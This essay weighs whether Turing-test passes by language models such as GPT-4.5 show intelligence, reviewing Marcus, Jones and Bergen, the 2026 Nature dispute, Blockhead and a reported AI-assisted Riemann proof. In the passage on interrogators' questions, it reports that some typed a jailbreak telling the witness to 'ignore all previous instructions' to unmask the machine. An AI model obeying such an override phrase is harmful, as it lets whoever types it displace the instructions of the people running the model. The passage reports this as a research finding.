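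Judges who asked questions live were at first much better at identifying the machine than judges who read transcripts. In an early version of the paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), live judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo side by side for between one and 20 exchanges, and identified the machine every time. They could choose questions to expose it, while the judges who read transcripts had only what the speakers had discussed. Live judges no longer had a perfect record against LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled.

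Zhang and colleagues found that reading more helped judges only slightly. Judges who read up to 48 entries did about as well as those who read 24, though the newest models became somewhat easier to spot. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports a similar pattern for group discussions on social media. Very short machine-written discussions were the hardest to tell from human ones, and overall accuracy was 61%.

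Expertise seems to help judges more than time does. In Zhang and colleagues' language tests, 33 AI experts recognised AI responses more accurately than other judges did. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples also beat untrained people. Trained judges can therefore detect the differences, at least in fixed texts from the models in that study.

None of these studies had a trained judge question a current model for hours. Jones and Bergen propose longer tests, expert interrogators, rewards for accuracy, and practice with feedback. Marcus's prediction about such a judge may well be correct, but it remains untested. Researchers have tested the part of his complaint that a few minutes were too few, and it has held up poorly for models with a persona.

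### Were the interrogators gullible?

Marcus's central claim is that all these systems, "From ELIZA to Goostman to ChatGPT 4.5", exploit people's tendency to over-attribute intelligence. The three-party test is a fair check on this claim because the interrogator, unlike the judges of 2014, had to reject one of the two witnesses. If interrogators had been willing to believe anything, they would have had to guess, and every machine would have won about half its games. Instead they rejected ELIZA 77% of the time and preferred GPT-4.5 with its persona 73% of the time. They were responding to real differences between the witnesses, though with GPT-4.5 those differences usually led them to the wrong choice.

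The interrogators' questions do support Marcus. In 61% of games they made small talk about the witness's day or personal details, and in half they asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. The few interrogators who typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate, though Jones and Bergen caution that they may simply have been better at the game. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models learn from a great deal of writing about such experiences.

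Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing linguistic style (27% of cases) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some said they could "just tell".

In both the two-party and three-party studies, people who said they knew more about language models were not reliably better at spotting them, and neither were frequent chatbot users. Marcus's view that informed judges see through the misdirection was plausible for Goostman, which gave canned replies. For language models, the result from Zhang's AI experts suggests that real expertise still helps somewhat, but the familiarity that ordinary users pick up does not seem to.

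Interrogators' reasons for choosing ELIZA are the evidence that fits Marcus's account least well. ELIZA won nearly a quarter of its games, and many interrogators picked it because it did not behave like the AI they knew. One explained that "they were sarcastic", and another wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude". These people expected a machine to be polite and helpful, and took ELIZA's failure to be either as a sign of a person. They were not crediting a simple program with understanding, as the ELIZA effect would suggest, though Jones and Bergen accept that some interrogators may have been gullible or inattentive.

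The same is true of interrogators who took ignorance as a human trait. They mistook the machine for a human partly because it seemed less intelligent than they thought a machine should be. These cases don't undermine Marcus's conclusion that the game is a poor measure of intelligence, and may even strengthen it. But they don't fit well with his explanation that people see too much intelligence in whatever sounds human.

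Jones and Bergen offer a different explanation. They argue that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and departs from their idea of an AI. In 1950, intelligence was the obvious thing a machine lacked, so a test of humanlikeness could serve as a test of intelligence. Now that computers do well at chess and arithmetic, interrogators look for other signs that a witness is human. This would also explain how a machine can be judged human more often than real people are, since some people fit the interrogator's idea of a human less well than others do.

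"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" argues that superficial tricks alone can't make a machine win a three-party test, though superficial faults can make it lose, because it has to seem more human than half of the people it meets. ELIZA's score partly supports this, but GPT-4.5's score rose from 36% to 73% when it was given a persona, with its abilities unchanged. The tricks seem to have decided the result among systems already fluent enough to use them convincingly. That fluency is an achievement, and Marcus's comparison with Goostman leaves it out.

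Marcus and the researchers Jones and Bergen disagree less about what a pass proves than the headlines suggested. Jones and Bergen wrote in 2024 that the test probably gives neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of intelligence and "at best provides probabilistic support". They therefore accept Marcus's weak claim in full. They disagree with his strong claim because they still want to count the test alongside other kinds of evidence, as a live and open-ended complement to fixed benchmarks.

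Marcus has since become more willing to accept that language models pass the test. In the 2025 post he called declarations of victory premature. That October he spoke at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, and Communications of the ACM's *Why It’s Time to Sunset the Turing Test* quotes him saying that language models "pretty arguably, do pass the Turing Test". He still called them "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the ELIZA effect. At the same meeting, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, said Turing had overestimated human intelligence, and the Cambridge professor Sarah Dillon said passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations. By then, Marcus was worried that society was placing "truly massive bets" on AGI being close, in large part because language models can pass the test.

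## The 2026 dispute over what a pass is evidence of

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), an essay published in Nature in February 2026, answered yes and counted a Turing test pass as part of the evidence. Most of the four academics who wrote it were at UC San Diego, where Jones and Bergen had run their Turing tests. (The linguist Leon Bergen, one of the four, is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the tests.) Marcus and two co-authors replied to the essay within weeks.

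### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each. They see no exact line between people, who clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which clearly doesn't.

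Chen and colleagues want to judge machines by the standard we apply to other people. They argue that we judge other people's intelligence without looking inside their heads. According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*: "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that best accounts for what we observe. If a student solves unfamiliar problems and can explain the solutions, the best explanation is usually that the student understands the subject.

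Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They think that leading language models have reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third.

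GPT-4.5's 73% win rate therefore supports only the lowest tier of their case. They write that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," so they accept Marcus's weak claim but reject his strong one.

Much of the essay answers objections to treating machines the same way. Language models make things up, but people also have false memories and state them confidently. Models have no body, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models don't set their own goals, but neither would an oracle that answered every question correctly and spoke only when asked.

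### The reply from Marcus and his co-authors

Marcus wrote the reply with Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, and Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour in Milan. Nature published a short version. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, published on Substack, gives the full argument.

They first object that tests can be gamed. Systems have reportedly passed the Turing test by exploiting "superficial conversational cues and the gullibility of non-expert evaluators", and they still use Eugene Goostman as their example. They add that developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on similar material. They cite medical models that stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable when the questions changed slightly.

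In the 2026 dispute, Goostman is a weak example of an unintelligent program that passed, because judges hardly ever picked it over the hidden person. GPT-4.5 won a three-party test, but using it as the example would assume that it is unintelligent, which is in dispute.

Their second objection is that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly outside the task.

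That warning is fair for a single task. But we doubt that the pigeons have a broader ability partly because they show so little sign of it elsewhere. If a pigeon could also hold a conversation and win a medal at a mathematics olympiad, its performance on the photographs would be a minor part of the evidence. Chen and colleagues rely on that kind of breadth.

The more recent example is *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), by Loru, Nudo and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi. They asked six models to label 2,286 news outlets as reliable or unreliable and compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess news sites. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, though two of them also labeled about a third of the reliable ones unreliable.

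Loru and colleagues then had 50 people without special training and a system built on Google's Gemini follow the same procedure. Each chose and ranked criteria, read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first, but Gemini gave more weight than people did to transparency about ownership, and less to manipulative language and professional writing.

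The reply uses this study to argue that models often reach the same verdicts as people by a different route. But the models' verdicts matched those of NewsGuard's experts, while the comparison of criteria was with lay people. Gemini rejected 77% of the outlets that the lay participants considered reliable, and the participants' verdicts bore no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Gemini's use of ownership as a criterion is closer to what professional fact-checkers do. The reply also says that models were confident where people held back, but the study's main text reports no measure of confidence, and both models and people had to give a yes-or-no verdict.

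Another result in the study supports the reply better. When Loru and colleagues gave an earlier Gemini model just an outlet's web address, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.86 to 0.78. The model had evidently learned about many of the outlets in training and did not need to assess the page. An informed person could also rate a famous newspaper from its name, but someone who saw only the rating might wrongly assume the model had evaluated the articles.

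The third objection is about what AGI means. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in many environments, including new ones, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it to success on tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues find that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set and check their work. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog response to the essay, similarly objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

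This part of the dispute is largely about which standard to use. Chen and colleagues compare a model with an individual person, who is also unreliable and knows little about most subjects. Marcus and his co-authors want dependable performance and self-direction. A model could meet the first standard and fail the second, but neither result would show how strongly a Turing test pass supports a claim of intelligence.

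### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block published the classic thought experiment about intelligent behaviour without intelligence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits him with the argument that a system could produce human-like output without any genuine cognitive processing.

A judge can type only a limited amount in a timed Turing test, so the number of possible opening messages is finite. In lecture slides, Grant (2022) describes a machine whose programmers give it a sensible reply to each opening, then to everything the judge could type next, and so on. The resulting tree contains a reply for every conversation that fits within the time limit. During the test, the machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and sends the stored reply.

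Such a machine, often called Blockhead, would do as well on the test as its programmers could. But it would only be looking up replies, and any intelligence in those replies would belong to the people who wrote them.

Nobody could build the machine in Block's example, because a 30-character alphabet allows more than 10^147 possible messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe has only roughly 10^80 atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, says the size doesn't matter because the example is conceptual and shows that intelligence can't simply consist in producing the right output.

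Maudlin then says that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good output without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent. Blockhead is a clear counterexample because we know exactly how it works and can see that no reasoning takes place during the conversation. We know much less about what happens inside a language model.

In another letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Engineers designed the models to predict the next piece of text, and he considers that mechanism enough to explain their behaviour. He argues that we have no such alternative explanation for human behaviour. To establish machine intelligence, he would want evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for what the machine does.

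No machine we fully understood could meet Vannacci's standard. People could not meet it either if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, but few would conclude from that explanation that people had never been intelligent. "Predicting text" also describes the task a model learns to do, but not how the model does it. Leon Bergen said of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building them.

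The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects inference to the best explanation in this case. He compares AI to stage magic. We don't consider whether the performers Penn and Teller have real magical powers, because we know that sleight of hand can only simulate magic. Similarly, he says, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning. If he is right, no test result could be evidence of intelligence. But Chen and colleagues deny this claim about computers, so the analogy only restates the disagreement.

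### How much should a pass change our minds?

Block's machine proves the weak claim. The strong claim depends on how often unintelligent machines pass compared with intelligent ones, and Bayes' rule turns that ratio into a change in the odds:

odds of intelligence after a pass = odds before × P(pass | intelligent) / P(pass | not intelligent)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before the test we give a machine a 20% chance of being intelligent (odds of 1 to 4), and that an intelligent machine would pass 90% of the time. The effect of a pass on our estimate then depends on how often unintelligent machines pass.

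| Chance that an unintelligent machine passes | Ratio | Chance of intelligence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 96% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 22% |

The weak claim is true in every row, since unintelligent machines sometimes pass. In the middle row they pass almost a third of the time, yet a pass still more than doubles the chance that the machine is intelligent. The strong claim is true only in the last row, where a pass barely changes the odds. Showing that a test can be fooled therefore does not show that it is worthless.

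The simplest programs seldom pass, as ELIZA's losses in San Diego showed. The dispute is about systems that have learned from an enormous amount of human writing but might not understand it.

Maudlin has a good argument that language models raise the chance of something unintelligent passing the test. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If the shopper learns that many people are making convincing imitations, the same glance is much weaker evidence. Companies have built language models to produce text like ours, so text that sounds human is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person or, as Maudlin says, an evolved alien. Chen and colleagues are right to ask for one standard, but a consistent standard has to account for where the behaviour came from.

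The other half of the ratio, how often intelligent machines pass, is also a problem for the Turing test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that general intelligence "would presumably entail strong benchmark performance". That is reasonable for an exam but less so for an imitation game, which an intelligent machine would lose if it admitted to being a machine. If intelligent machines often fail, the ratio falls, and a pass is weaker evidence of intelligence even when unintelligent machines rarely pass.

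Chen and colleagues can reply that they never relied on a single test. Three independent tests with a ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 27, enough to raise the 20% in the example to 87%. But the ratios multiply only if an unintelligent machine that passes one test is no more likely to pass the others. If training on similar questions gets a machine through all three, the second and third passes add little. The complaint about developers training models on tests therefore matters most here, and problems that nobody had solved before are especially valuable as evidence.

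### Counting failures but not successes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that behavioural similarity alone "provides no insight" into whether a model has the processes that general intelligence needs. Yet their evidence that models lack those processes is also largely behavioural, such as unstable answers, overconfidence and losing track during long tasks. It is hard to see why these failures should reveal so much about a model's internal processes if successful behaviour reveals nothing about them.

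They can defend some of this asymmetry. A model might answer a question correctly because it has seen the answer before. If it then fails when someone changes an irrelevant detail, the failure suggests that it never had the general skill. An intelligent system would rarely fail in that way, so the failure is strong evidence against intelligence. And since general intelligence requires breadth, failures in many areas count against it even if a model does brilliantly in others.

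But by the same reasoning, some successes are strong evidence, when memory or a trick is unlikely to produce them. Failures also need to be compared with human performance. In the news study, ordinary people's verdicts were not meaningfully related to the experts', and no one concludes that ordinary people lack general intelligence. Elisa Freschi, another commenter on Daily Nous, answers that AI's mistakes are completely different in kind from ours. That may show that a model works differently from a person, which Chen and colleagues accept when they call it an "alien" intelligence.

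The reply also cites economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about whether AI is intelligent, because companies may be slow to adopt a capable system, and Chen and colleagues don't consider profitability part of intelligence.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Of AI's successes, Quattrociocchi and colleagues discussed mathematics most directly. By early 2026, AI had helped solve several of the many problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they said these solutions mostly came from quickly searching and recombining existing techniques, and that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure.

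That was a reasonable description at the time. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) quoted a new paper on AI-assisted solutions, which called such problems "low-hanging fruit" that the right expert could easily have solved.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a nearly 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026). By July, Fortune (2026) was describing a rapidly growing list of solved problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The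 proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community verified it.

The Riemann hypothesis was well known, so obscurity cannot explain why it remained open. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made a similar point in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). People had named the hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one to watch, whereas with earlier results it was fair to ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it.

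Marcus responded two days after the announcement in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. He added that the proof was inelegant at 250,000 pages and that, as far as he had heard, it had introduced no new techniques. It also depended on Lean and its vast library of existing mathematics, and fields such as medicine and business have nothing similar to check an answer against. He compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was amazing but did not generalise to much else. (In September the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had called an AI result on the equations of fluid motion "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", according to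 Scientific American, and he meant that it was a turning point.)

The complaint about length was soon out of date. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that within days Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

Two other accounts bear on Marcus's point about human guidance. In August, Anthropic had reported that an unreleased version of Claude, when simply asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, failed but improved a related result. It raised the proven minimum share of the relevant numbers that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The journalist Jesse Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that Alpöge gave Claude more credit for the November proof than he gave himself.

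Marcus also argues that if AGI had arrived, the proof would not have needed a human mathematician. That standard is far above human general intelligence, since no mathematician had proved the hypothesis in 167 years. Needing an expert's help to prove it doesn't show that a system falls short of human level.

His best remaining argument is that success where a computer can check every step doesn't establish competence where nobody can easily check the answer. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since he expects the methods to extend to whatever "you can definitely test", but this alarms him because he thinks it includes AI research. The proof therefore leaves room for doubt about AGI in Marcus's sense, but it is much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than the results he and his co-authors played down in February.

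The proof is evidence of Claude's intelligence, but it does not support the Turing test, because Claude did not produce it by passing as a person. To show that the test measures intelligence, researchers would have to show that systems that do well on it are also more capable in other ways, and the near-tie between GPT-4o and ELIZA is a reason to doubt that. The proof is better evidence than a pass partly because it avoids the objection Marcus has made since 2014. Lean checks each step of an argument by fixed rules, so a charming manner or a change of subject cannot affect the result.
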